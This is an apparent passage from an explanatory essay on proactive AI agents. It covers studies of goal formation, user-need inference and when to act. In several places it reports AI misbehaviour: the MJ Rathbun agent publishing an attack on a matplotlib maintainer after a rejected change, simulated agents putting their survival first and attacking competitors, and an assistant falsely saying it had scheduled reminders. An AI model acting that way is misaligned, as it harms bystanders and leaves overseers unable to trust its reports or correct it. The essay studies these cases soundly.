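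OpenClaw once had an experimental feature that came closer to goal formation. It picked out things to follow up on from the user's conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat. For example, if the user mentioned a job interview on Tuesday, it might ask on Wednesday how the interview went. The developers removed the feature in version 2026.8.1 and now tell users who want a reminder to schedule one explicitly.

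Other developers wake their agents in much the same way. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the Hermes agent also sends the model a recurring instruction as a normal user message. The model therefore always receives something that looks like a request, even when the user has asked for nothing. Researchers can test what the model does when that message contains no task.

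### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six commercial models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, but no task. The models could not run programs or act on anything outside the experiment. Each time a model finished a response, the harness started it again with its earlier messages and thoughts. Szeider called each round a cycle and ran every model three times, with ten cycles per run, for a total of eighteen runs.

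He sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
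| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by reviewing from memory how ants find food, because some computer algorithms imitate the chemical trails that ants leave. In the third cycle it proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to steer the simulated ants away from bad routes. It spent the remaining cycles working out the mathematics and writing a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the code in its reasoning and listed four bugs to fix. In another run, Gemini predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, did something else, and reported the failed prediction as a discovery.

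These agents adopted goals that no request specified, and some kept to them for several cycles. But an agent that set itself a project was arguably doing what it was told. The system prompt described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose proactively what to explore. In the Gemini run, the operator also told the agent that it had to generate its own goals. The harness restarted the model after every response, so it could not stop.

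The table's regularity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Szeider ran each model only three times and at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and a low setting tends to make repeated runs alike. This can't fully explain the regularity, since Grok ran at zero and still produced all three patterns. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training on human text, not to self-awareness.

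*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger experiment, had different results. It put ten models into simulated public-service offices. Each office was a folder of records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, containing problems that an agent could find and work on. Only the agent could change the folder, so no new event could prompt the agent to act. The models ran under three open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task.", and under a fourth that asked for a short summary of the files. There were 2,400 runs of up to fifty turns each.

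In the open-ended runs, the agents opened the records 96.9 per cent of the time but produced a file or set themselves a task only 18.7 per cent of the time. In 80.3 per cent of runs, they wrote nothing and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. Much of their activity was rereading the same files. When the prompt asked for a summary, the agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs, but in only half of them did they read the records they were supposed to summarise.

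Kozachek and Srivastava also compared these results with 1,000 earlier runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The models produced something in 16 per cent of the open-ended runs there, about the same rate as in the offices. The rate varied far more between models than between settings. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything in the offices. Apertus-8B did in 90 per cent of its runs, but much of what it wrote was filler.

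Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model in both Szeider's experiment and this larger one. It pursued a line of inquiry about itself in all three of its runs in Szeider's experiment. In the larger experiment's open-ended runs, it produced a file or a self-chosen task 10.7 per cent of the time in the nearly empty folder and 32.2 per cent of the time in the offices. The two experiments counted different things, since Szeider's agents could pursue a project just by writing about it. But the contrast suggests that whether a model seems to have projects of its own depends heavily on what behaviour the prompt encourages, what tools the model has and whether it can stop.

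Some of the apparent idleness was probably the agent trying to ask for instructions. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction in 32.4 per cent of the open-ended office runs, compared with 1.2 per cent of runs in the nearly empty folder. It could not message anyone, so Kozachek and Srivastava recorded this as inaction.

Most of the ten models were also small or old by late 2026. In a follow-up, the researchers told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, and nine of the ten behaved almost as they had in the main experiment. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one of the hidden problems in 87 per cent of its runs. In 35 per cent of runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Stronger models may therefore be much more ready to find work for themselves, but the follow-up told the agents to look at the files, so it did not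 test whether they would act without direction.

Training may explain part of the passivity, because a model that learns to finish assigned tasks may learn little about what to do without one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training models by trial and error on set tasks can make them worse at exploring. The researchers gave agents a hundred steps to explore simulated environments without a task and counted how many important places, objects and states the agents found.

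Experimenters often give agents goals without meaning to. In *TerraLingua* (2026), many agents share a simulated world, and the default prompt tells them they have "no set goal" but then suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing or fighting. The experiment also included a condition without any such text, which is a fairer test of what the models would do unaided.

People worry that an agent might try to keep itself running, since it can't achieve much once it is switched off. None of Szeider's agents tried to outlast their sessions or asked for more capabilities, but they had few means of doing so and nothing in the experiment threatened them. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) cites a simulation he ran with Takashi Ikegami in which resources were scarce and some language-model agents put their own survival ahead of their assigned task, even attacking competitors. Self-preservation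 may therefore depend on the situation, though these agents may also have been following a pattern learned from stories about fights for resources.

### Stable preferences and the pursuit of goals

If a model has goals of its own, its choices should be consistent across many situations. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests this by asking models to choose between outcomes and checking whether a utility function could explain their answers. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome so that the model prefers A to B whenever *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B). No such function exists for a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

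Uncertain outcomes allow a stricter check. If a gamble gives outcome A with probability *p* and outcome C otherwise, its expected utility is:

*p* × *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(C)

*Utility Engineering* finds that models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and interprets this as the emergence of value systems. For example, suppose that a model's earlier choices imply utilities of 10 for vaccinating a village, 4 for repairing a museum roof and 0 for changing nothing. An even chance of vaccinating the village or changing nothing has an expected utility of 5, so a coherent model should prefer it to repairing the roof for certain.

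The coherence is evidence that models don't answer such questions at random, but it is weaker evidence that they have goals. A model that had learned what sensible people generally prefer would also answer consistently, even if it never tried to bring about the outcomes it chose. *Utility Engineering* asks whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions, and stated choices can't settle that. What a model identifies as important can be a poor guide to what it will do. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended office runs, nine of the models named at least one of the problems in the records 72 per cent of the time but worked on one only 4.3 per cent of the time.

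A second line of research studies effort instead of opinions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities. Suppose separate tests show that a model can look up and compare fares accurately, but when asked for the cheapest of forty flights, it checks only six and recommends one of those. The shortfall counts against its goal-directedness because it could have done better. A model that could not compare fares might give the same wrong answer without being less goal-directed. Across four main tasks, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of full goal-directedness.

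*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines how to separate lack of ability from lack of a goal. The researchers first tested what an agent could do, then changed its surroundings. The agent performed well when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But it was affected by features that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. This approach could eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour or its own account.

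Both of these studies gave the models goals, so they measure how firmly a model holds a goal once it has one. Experiments like Szeider's record which goals appear when nobody assigns any. An agent might do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that finishes every assignment but does nothing between them would be highly goal-directed but have few goals that its user hadn't supplied.

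### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an agent outside any laboratory appeared to adopt a goal its operator had not requested. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to speed up the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post said he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

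The account presented itself as an agent named MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh investigated it in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the person who ran the agent eventually contacted him anonymously. The operator described a social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

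The agent also had what OpenClaw calls a soul document, a file describing its character that the model reads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to push back when it was right and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. The "only real rule" was not to leak private information or behave obnoxiously. The file also invited the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

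Nobody disputes that the account proposed the code, that Shambaugh rejected it or that the post appeared. It is less certain whether the agent or its operator decided to attack him. Activity records in The Shamblog show the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing most of the work, but the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point. The records are therefore better evidence of who wrote the post than of whose idea it was. The AI Incident Database, which dates the incident to 11 February, describes the agent's role only as alleged.

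Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and they rest partly on an account from an anonymous operator who has a reason to play down their involvement.

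If the operator was telling the truth, the agent formed a goal, though within very broad instructions. It had been asked to write things like a blog post about a rejected proposal, but not to research the reviewer and try to damage his reputation, which seems to have broken the soul document's one firm rule. The attack would then be unprompted, but it would be proactive in Tang and colleagues' sense only if the agent was aiming at a benefit its operator would endorse.

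### The argument from origin

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still deny that the goals belong to the agent, on the following grounds:

1. Every goal of a program traces back to its training, its instructions or the data it reads.
2. A goal that traces back to others is not one's own.
3. Therefore, no program has goals of its own.

The claim about programs is true if "traces back" refers to causes. Apart from some randomness in how a model picks its words, it is hard to see where else a goal could come from. But it is false if it means that somebody specified each goal in advance, since Szeider's prompt did not mention ants and nobody had asked for a new kind of pheromone. The argument therefore works only if having outside causes is enough to stop a goal from being one's own.

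Human upbringing makes it hard to accept that a goal isn't an agent's own if outside causes produced it. A woman raised by two cellists may want more than anything to play in an orchestra. She did not choose her parents, her ear for music or the cello in the living room, and together these may fully explain her ambition. By that standard, the ambition is not hers, and it is doubtful whether anybody has ever had a goal of their own. A person could accept that conclusion, but the standard would then no longer distinguish people from programs.

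A better defence of the argument is that parents and AI companies shape goals in different ways. Parents can encourage a child to practise the cello, but they can't make the child want to be a cellist. A company trains a model towards behaviour it has selected, and an operator can quickly redirect the agent by changing a line in a soul document. This difference matters, but it concerns how much control others have over the goal, not where the goal came from. If an employer could rewrite a woman's ambitions overnight, her claim to them would be weak even if she had first thought of them herself.

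On another account, usually associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a goal is an agent's own only if the agent endorses it. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't, and on this account the wish is more his own than the craving. It is hard to know how much evidence a language model's answer provides when it is asked whether it endorses a goal. MJ Rathbun wrote of its soul document, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me", and called the document the best summary of what it tried to be. A model that has just read a file describing its character is likely to write something like this whether or not it endorses the description.

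Szeider's experiment gives another reason for caution. After the tenth cycle, he had each of the six models take over every agent's history and rate, from 1 to 10, how much experience it had as that agent. Ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9 depending on the model. The question was about experience, not goals, but the answers evidently depended at least as much on the model as on what the agent had done. An agent's endorsement of a goal would be more convincing if it showed in behaviour, for example if the agent kept to the goal when the prompt offered an easier one.

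Persistence is easier to observe. On Bratman's account, an intention lasts and shapes later choices. The o3 agent's work on its ant algorithm meets this condition for eight cycles, with the help of a harness that kept feeding the agent its own history. An OpenClaw agent likewise starts each session afresh and relies on its files for a record of what it was doing. People use diaries too, but a cellist who lost her diary would still want to play, whereas an agent that lost its files would keep only the general tendencies from its training. Persistence also can't be sufficient for having a goal of one's own, since a thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees for decades.

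The most demanding account of having one's own goals requires the ability to revise a goal for a reason. Autotelic programs cannot revise the measure of progress that guides them in this way. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, find a similar limit in proactive systems generally. These systems take the goals and the criteria for success as already specified, whether they predict needs, carry out long plans or negotiate with the user over who should act.

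MJ Rathbun may have been an exception, since it could edit the document that described its aims. Shambaugh thinks it possible that the agent added some of the combative lines itself, but he calls the process a random walk, steered by the original text and by the places the agent visited online. Drifting into a new goal is different from changing one's mind. To distinguish the two, a researcher could give an agent a good reason to abandon a goal and, in other runs, a bad reason in the same confident tone. An agent that can change its mind about its goals should give up the goal mainly for the good reason, and should not take it up again a few sessions later. The agent could judge its goals by standards it got from others, since people also judge their ambitions by values they learned from somebody else.

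One of Szeider's runs comes close to this test. Claude Opus 4.1 had been linking its nature to Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. When the operator questioned the connection, it conceded that it tended towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories instead. It may have changed course because of the content of the objection, or only because someone objected.

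## How an agent guesses what a person needs

A personal assistant needs to know its user's goals more than it needs goals of its own. The woman with the Thursday email has not said whether she wants the meeting, so her agent has to guess from what it can observe. Most systems built for this record events on a computer or phone, group them into episodes, and infer from them what the person is trying to do. They then suggest something the person may need, often with an estimate of how likely the guess is to be right.

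*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) defines a goal as a task that has the user's attention, and a need as information or an automated action that would save her time or effort in achieving that goal. If the woman's goal is to attend the meeting, for example, she may need to know that she has a dentist's appointment half an hour after it starts.

### Turning events into episodes

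A raw record of computer use is a long list of clicks, keystrokes, window titles and screenshots, few of which show what the person is trying to do. A program therefore has to turn them into descriptions closer to those a person would give. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) group adjacent inputs of the same type, such as two quick clicks, and keep the screenshots from just before and after each group. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then processes up to sixty screenshots at a time and writes captions such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar."

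These choices heavily affect the quality of the captions. The researchers had another model score the captions from 0 to 1 for similarity to descriptions written by people. The captions scored 0.48 when the vision-language model received a ten-minute session all at once, and 0.70 when it received the session in pieces, with only the screenshots around each input and a record of the keystrokes. Without the keystrokes, the model tended to miss brief actions such as typing a single command.

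Next, the program has to decide where one episode ends and another begins. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts a new event whenever the person switches to another application. This rule is easy to apply, but it would count reading the colleague's email, checking the calendar and looking up the journey time as three events, although they serve one aim. A person may also pursue several aims in a single browser window. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests models on sequences of screenshots that interleave several intentions, with misleading stretches in between.

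### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Researchers at Microsoft began the Lumière project in 1993 to work out what users of its software were trying to do. Before building a model, they tested whether people could work this out. Experts in another room gave advice to volunteers who were working on tasks in the Excel spreadsheet program. The experts could see the screen but did not know what the tasks were, and the volunteers believed that an experimental help system was following their progress.

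The experts could identify people's goals, but they found it difficult and were usually uncertain. Bad advice caused problems even though the volunteers knew that the system was experimental. The volunteers often took irrelevant advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then saw them using those features, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts became more cautious and said that their advice applied only if the person was trying to do a particular thing.

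The studies also showed that someone who needs help may search through several menus, pause suddenly after a burst of activity, undo what she has just done, or take more steps than necessary. Excel did not report behaviour in this much detail, so the researchers worked with its developers on a special version that reported smaller events, such as opening a menu. They also wrote a language for combining these events into patterns, such as scrolling and then doing nothing for ten seconds.

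Lumière interpreted the patterns with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. In one part of the network, whether the user would welcome help affects how likely she is to pause and to search through menus. Her expertise and the task's difficulty affect whether she needs help, and a distraction can also make her pause.

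The program starts with a probability that the user wants help and updates it as evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | wants help) / P(evidence | does not want help)

In an example with invented numbers, a user wants help 10 per cent of the time, so the odds that she wants it now are 1 to 9. She pauses, which is three times as likely if she wants help (0.6 against 0.2). The odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. She has also just searched through several menus, which is five times as likely if she wants help (0.5 against 0.1). If the two signs are otherwise independent, the odds become 5 to 3, a probability of about 0.63.

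If the program also knows that her phone rang just before the pause, it should give the pause almost no weight, because she would probably have paused anyway. That leaves only the menu search as evidence that she wants help, and the probability falls to about 0.36. A simple rule that offers help after every pause would not take the phone into account.

The Excel prototype used similar reasoning to estimate which of about forty problems the user had. Experts supplied the probabilities and the rate at which older evidence should count for less, since a menu search twenty actions ago is weak evidence of what the user needs now. Horvitz and colleagues demonstrate the prototype but give no figures for how often it guessed correctly.

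In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which was based on Lumière but left out much of it.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Actions | Combinations of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | A stored profile, updated as she worked | Not considered |
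| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from her actions | Analysed separately from her actions |
| Unrequested help | When the probability passed a threshold she could set | Did not use the estimate that she wanted help |

The last difference is surprising because many people remember Clippy, the Assistant's paperclip character, for interrupting them. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant offered its inferences about the user's needs only when she asked for help, so the interruptions did not come from Lumière's calculation that a person would welcome one.

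### Describing a person in sentences

Lumière could consider only the problems that its designers had put into the network. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, avoid this limit by having language models write down whatever they infer about a person. Their system, called a general user model, works as follows:

1. It takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a vision-language model transcribes the screen and describes what she did. A filter tries to remove anything she would not expect the system to record.
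2. A language model explains how the observation relates to the user and writes a proposition about her. It gives the proposition a confidence from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly it will go out of date.
3. The system searches for earlier propositions on the same subject.
4. The language model revises the earlier propositions in the light of the new one and sets new confidences.

In one of the paper's examples, the system has recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. When she then sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system revises the proposition to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract her and raises the confidence to 10, which seems high for so little evidence.

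The researchers also built an assistant, Gumbo, that turns these propositions into possible needs. For each new proposition, it gathers related ones, generates five suggestions and estimates how likely the user is to find each one valuable. When the first author received a wedding invitation, Gumbo, which had inferred that he owned no suitable clothes and had little money, found a place where he could rent a suit.

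Eighteen people each let the system process their last 200 emails, then judged a sample of the propositions it had written about them. They rated 76 per cent accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Versions without the search step, or without both searching and revising, were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full system's propositions. The full system's confidence scores were also better than those of the version that revised without searching.

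Shaikh and colleagues measured the confidences with the Brier score. For each proposition, *p* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A true proposition with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, while a false one adds 0.81. The full system scored 0.17 on the emails, and the version without searching scored 0.36.

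Shaikh and colleagues describe the full system as well calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than a constant confidence would achieve. A program that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the average accuracy, would score about 0.18. In a second study, five people used Gumbo on their own computers for five days. They judged 79 per cent of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the score of about 0.17 that a constant confidence of 0.79 would have achieved.

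Most of the error came from underconfidence. This is safer than overconfidence, but an assistant that relied on these confidence scores would hold back some good suggestions. Even so, a model's stated confidence can help separate good guesses from bad ones. In *PULSE* (2026), a study of cancer survivors, a model judged whether people wanted help managing their emotions. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to yes and no cases, was 65.5 per cent when its confidence was around 0.4 and 92.2 per cent when it was at least 0.85.

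True propositions about a person did not always lead to useful suggestions. Participants rated 25 per cent of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. One of the best was a plan for moving house that took account of the participant's budget, roommate and moving date. Other suggestions came too late, when the person had finished the task or was about to. The participants also knew the researchers, directly or through an acquaintance, and may have rated the suggestions generously.

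### Training on accepted tasks and real requests

Gumbo used language models with no special training in finding people's needs. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to propose a task that the user might accept, directly from events. In their opening example, which is much like the Thursday email, John writes to suggest a meeting and the agent offers to schedule it. The model receives recent events, the user's activities and the state of the computer, and it can propose a task or nothing.

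The researchers recorded people's computer use, merged the events into coherent segments and had a language model describe them in ordinary sentences. They used these recordings as a pattern for artificial scenarios about coding, writing and daily life, which produced 6,790 training events. Three people judged each proposed task in a smaller collection. They could accept the task, reject it, or decide that the events did not call for any help. A second model learned to imitate their judgements and scored 91.8 per cent when tested against them on a separate set.

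This score and the main results use F1, which combines precision, the share of proposed tasks that the user would accept, with recall, the share of real needs that the agent catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 233 events from real computer use, the best trained model reached an F1 of 66.47 per cent, up from 60.74 per cent before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 64.60 per cent. The trained model's recall was 100 per cent but its precision was only 49.78 per cent, which means it hardly ever missed a need but half of its proposals were unwanted. Because an agent can raise its recall by proposing something at every opportunity, F1 favours agents that rarely stay silent. The model that imitated human judges also decided which proposals counted as accepted, so the result depends on how well it learned their standards.

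*ProAgentBench* uses people's own requests instead of judgements about proposed tasks. It contains 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. In about a quarter of the events, the person was using an AI tool, which the benchmark treats as a sign that they needed help. A model has to predict from the previous five minutes of activity whether the person is about to seek help and, if so, what kind.

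Without special training, the best model was right about when to help 64.4 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that about half of the test moments were real requests, so a program that always said yes would score about 50 per cent. The best score for predicting the kind of help needed was 38.2 per cent. *ProAgentBench* concludes that it is easier to tell when to help than how, but the question of when has only two possible answers, compared with several for how. Looking up information made up 35.1 per cent of the AI use in the data, so a program that always guessed this category might do almost as well as the best model.

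Training on real behaviour helped much more than training on artificial examples. Learning from 741 real examples raised one small model's accuracy on timing from 57.3 to 74.0 per cent, while the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62.1 per cent. One difference is that people make requests in bursts with long gaps between them, whereas requests timed by a language model were spread much more evenly. These results are a reason to be wary of Lu's approach, which used mostly artificial events for training.

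Real requests are also an incomplete record of what people need, because people ask only for help they have thought of. When one of Gumbo's users was considering a new framework for her research, Gumbo prepared an outline in the format she usually used. She was delighted, but she had not thought to ask for one. A benchmark based on requests would record that she needed nothing at that moment, and a model trained on it would learn not to offer help in such cases.

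Shaikh, Teutschbein and their colleagues trained models to predict what a person would do next and compared the predictions with what the person did, so they needed neither requests nor judgements. They used a month of phone activity from twenty people and trained a separate model for each. On average, 17.1 per cent of the predicted sequences closely matched what followed, rising to 26 per cent among the most confident tenth. But a person's next action may not be what she needs. In one of the researchers' examples, someone snoozes her alarm three times. A model might correctly predict that she will snooze it again without identifying whether she needs more sleep or help getting up.

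### One email and several possible goals

The Thursday email has the same problem. It fits a user who wants to accept, one who would prefer another day, and one who hopes her colleague will forget the meeting. Reading the message more carefully won't help, because her colleague wrote it and it mainly shows what he wants.

Her behaviour may help the agent guess what she needs. Suppose she reads the email, closes it without replying and opens her calendar. The table gives invented probabilities for each goal before and after the agent sees her open the calendar.

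| Her goal | Probability before | Chance that she opens the calendar | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Postpone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Ignore | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The agent can now almost rule out that she wants to ignore the invitation. But she would be just as likely to check her calendar if she wanted to accept as if she wanted to postpone, so the odds between these two goals are still 5 to 3. Those odds come entirely from what the agent believed beforehand, perhaps that she usually accepts this colleague's invitations. The dentist's appointment makes postponing more likely, although she could also move the appointment or leave the meeting early.

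Past behaviour is often a weak guide to what a person needs. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two months of phone records from 91 people and separated one-off intentions from recurring preferences and routines. For most people, one-off intentions were the most common, and some had no clear routines. Even a reliable habit may not apply in an unusual situation, so *Vision* (2026) proposes that an assistant should become more certain as it observes routines and less certain when the user enters an unfamiliar situation.

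More observation can't always settle the matter either. The woman may already have discussed the meeting with her colleague in the corridor, where the agent could not hear them. Or she may not have decided yet, so there is no goal for the agent to discover.

An agent can sometimes identify what a person needs without knowing their goal, because different goals may create the same need. If an invitation clashes with a woman's dentist appointment, knowing about the clash would help her whether she wants to accept or postpone. A drafted acceptance would help only if she wants to accept, so the agent has to be more certain of her goal before preparing one.

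Lu and colleagues found that agents did much better when they could propose up to three tasks instead of one. The share of GPT-4o-mini's proposals that the judging model accepted rose from 35 to 65 per cent, counting a set as accepted if any task in it was. Part of the gain comes from having more chances, but the result suggests that when an agent's first guess was rejected, it often had a better alternative. Offering three options also gives the user more to read, and the agent must still decide whether to offer anything at all.

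### Wrong guesses and poor remedies

Suppose a colleague invites a woman to a meeting. If she wants to ignore the invitation and her agent drafts an acceptance, it has guessed her need wrongly. If she wants another time and the agent proposes Friday, when the colleague is on holiday, it has guessed her need correctly but offered a poor solution. The agent could avoid the first mistake by knowing her better, but it would need access to the colleague's calendar to avoid the second.

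Gumbo's users labelled 20.69 per cent of its suggestions as on the right track but badly carried out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, although it could not schedule them. A correct guess can be useful even when the remedy is poor. Another participant had been putting off a podcast that her adviser had recommended. Gumbo correctly guessed that she needed to deal with it and wrote an outline connecting it to her work. She thought the connections were worthless, but the outline finally got her to listen.

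*Act2Intention* (2026) divides its agent into separate parts for understanding, predicting and carrying out the user's intentions, which should make it easier to find where a mistake began. The user's reaction often leaves this unclear. When she dismisses a suggestion, she may have needed no help, needed different help, or been busy. If the agent treats every dismissal as a wrong guess about what she needed, it may stop noticing a problem that she would still like it to solve.

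Some agents nevertheless learn from these reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that writes down the user's likely goal before deciding whether to help. If the user gives a thumbs-down, or dismisses a suggestion without opening it in full, Coco treats that as a sign that it should have stayed silent. If the user asks for help while Coco is silent, it records a missed need. Ten people used Coco for a week, and an approximate F1 based on these signals rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The improvement suggests that even ambiguous reactions are informative, though the score could not include needs that people never mentioned.

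An agent can be misled when a user accepts its suggestion, as Lumière's experts found when people followed their irrelevant advice. The user's changes to a suggestion may be more informative than whether she accepts it. Suppose the agent drafts a reply accepting an invitation. If she deletes it and writes to ask for another day, the agent guessed the wrong goal. If the draft already asks for another day and she changes only Friday to Monday, the agent guessed the goal correctly but needs to find better times.

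## How an agent decides whether to stay silent, ask or act

An agent that has guessed what a person wants must still decide what to do about it. Suppose the agent with the Thursday email estimates a 60 per cent chance that its user wants to accept the meeting. It could accept for her, ask her, or leave the message alone. The choice depends on both that probability and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Opening a calendar window by mistake does less harm than sending a reply by mistake, so the agent can open the window on a less certain guess.

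*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed the best-known rule for this choice. It concerns mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the program can take the lead. Under this rule, an agent should act unprompted only when it expects acting to be worth more to the user than doing nothing.

### LookOut

Horvitz explained the rule using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that added scheduling help to Outlook email. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or acted without asking.

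When LookOut acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it found only a rough date, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. A wrong guess therefore did little harm, and often left the user near the right page. LookOut did not answer the email, so it did not go as far as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf.

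In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". It waited longer for an answer when the user probably wanted help, or when she made a noise like "hmmm". If she didn't respond, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply.

LookOut also delayed its offers of help so that they didn't come too soon. The researchers recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. People took longer over longer messages, up to a point where the delay levelled off, and LookOut timed its offers to match. It could also learn an individual user's timing, and it kept collecting examples for its classifier by noting which messages led the user to open the calendar.

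### Four outcomes and a threshold

If asking is left out for now, there are four possible outcomes, because the agent either acts or stays silent and the user either has the goal or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, according to how good it is for the user. These are invented utilities for the Thursday email, where acting means accepting the meeting:

| | She wants to accept | She does not |
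|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts for her | 1 | 0.4 |
| Agent stays silent | 0.2 | 1 |

An unwanted acceptance scores 0.4 because the user has to write to her colleague and withdraw. Silence when she wanted help scores 0.2 because she has to deal with the email herself and might forget.

If *p* is the probability that she wants to accept, the expected utilities of the two options are:

accepting = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6*p*

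silence = *p* × 0.2 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 0.8*p*

Accepting gets better as *p* rises and silence gets worse. They are equal at the threshold *p*\*, which depends on two losses:

*p*\* = loss from acting when unwanted / (loss from acting when unwanted + loss from silence when wanted)

An unwanted acceptance loses 0.6 compared with silence, and an unhelpful silence loses 0.8 compared with accepting. The threshold probability is therefore 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. An agent that can't ask should accept above this probability and stay silent below it.

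The threshold for acting depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should require a higher probability that the user wants help. If an unwanted acceptance were worth only 0.2, for example, the threshold would rise to 0.5. Silence is worse when a user who wants help is in a hurry. If that silence were worth 0 instead of 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.375. Knowing only that the user is "busy" is therefore not enough to decide whether the agent should be more cautious or less. Screen size also matters, since an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance if it doesn't cover the user's work.

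### Adding a question

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants help, but better than acting if they don't. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 in either case, because the user gets the right result but has to stop and answer.

Asking is better than silence when 0.8 is greater than 1 − 0.8*p*, or when *p* is above 0.25. Accepting is better than asking when 0.4 + 0.6*p* is greater than 0.8, or when *p* is above about 0.67. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the agent asks when *p* is between them. When *p* is 60 per cent, silence is worth 0.52, accepting 0.76 and asking 0.8, so the agent asks.

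Now suppose she is preparing a presentation and would find a question more annoying than usual. The designer lowers the value of asking to 0.7 and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| | Stay silent | Ask | Accept for her |
|---|---|---|---|
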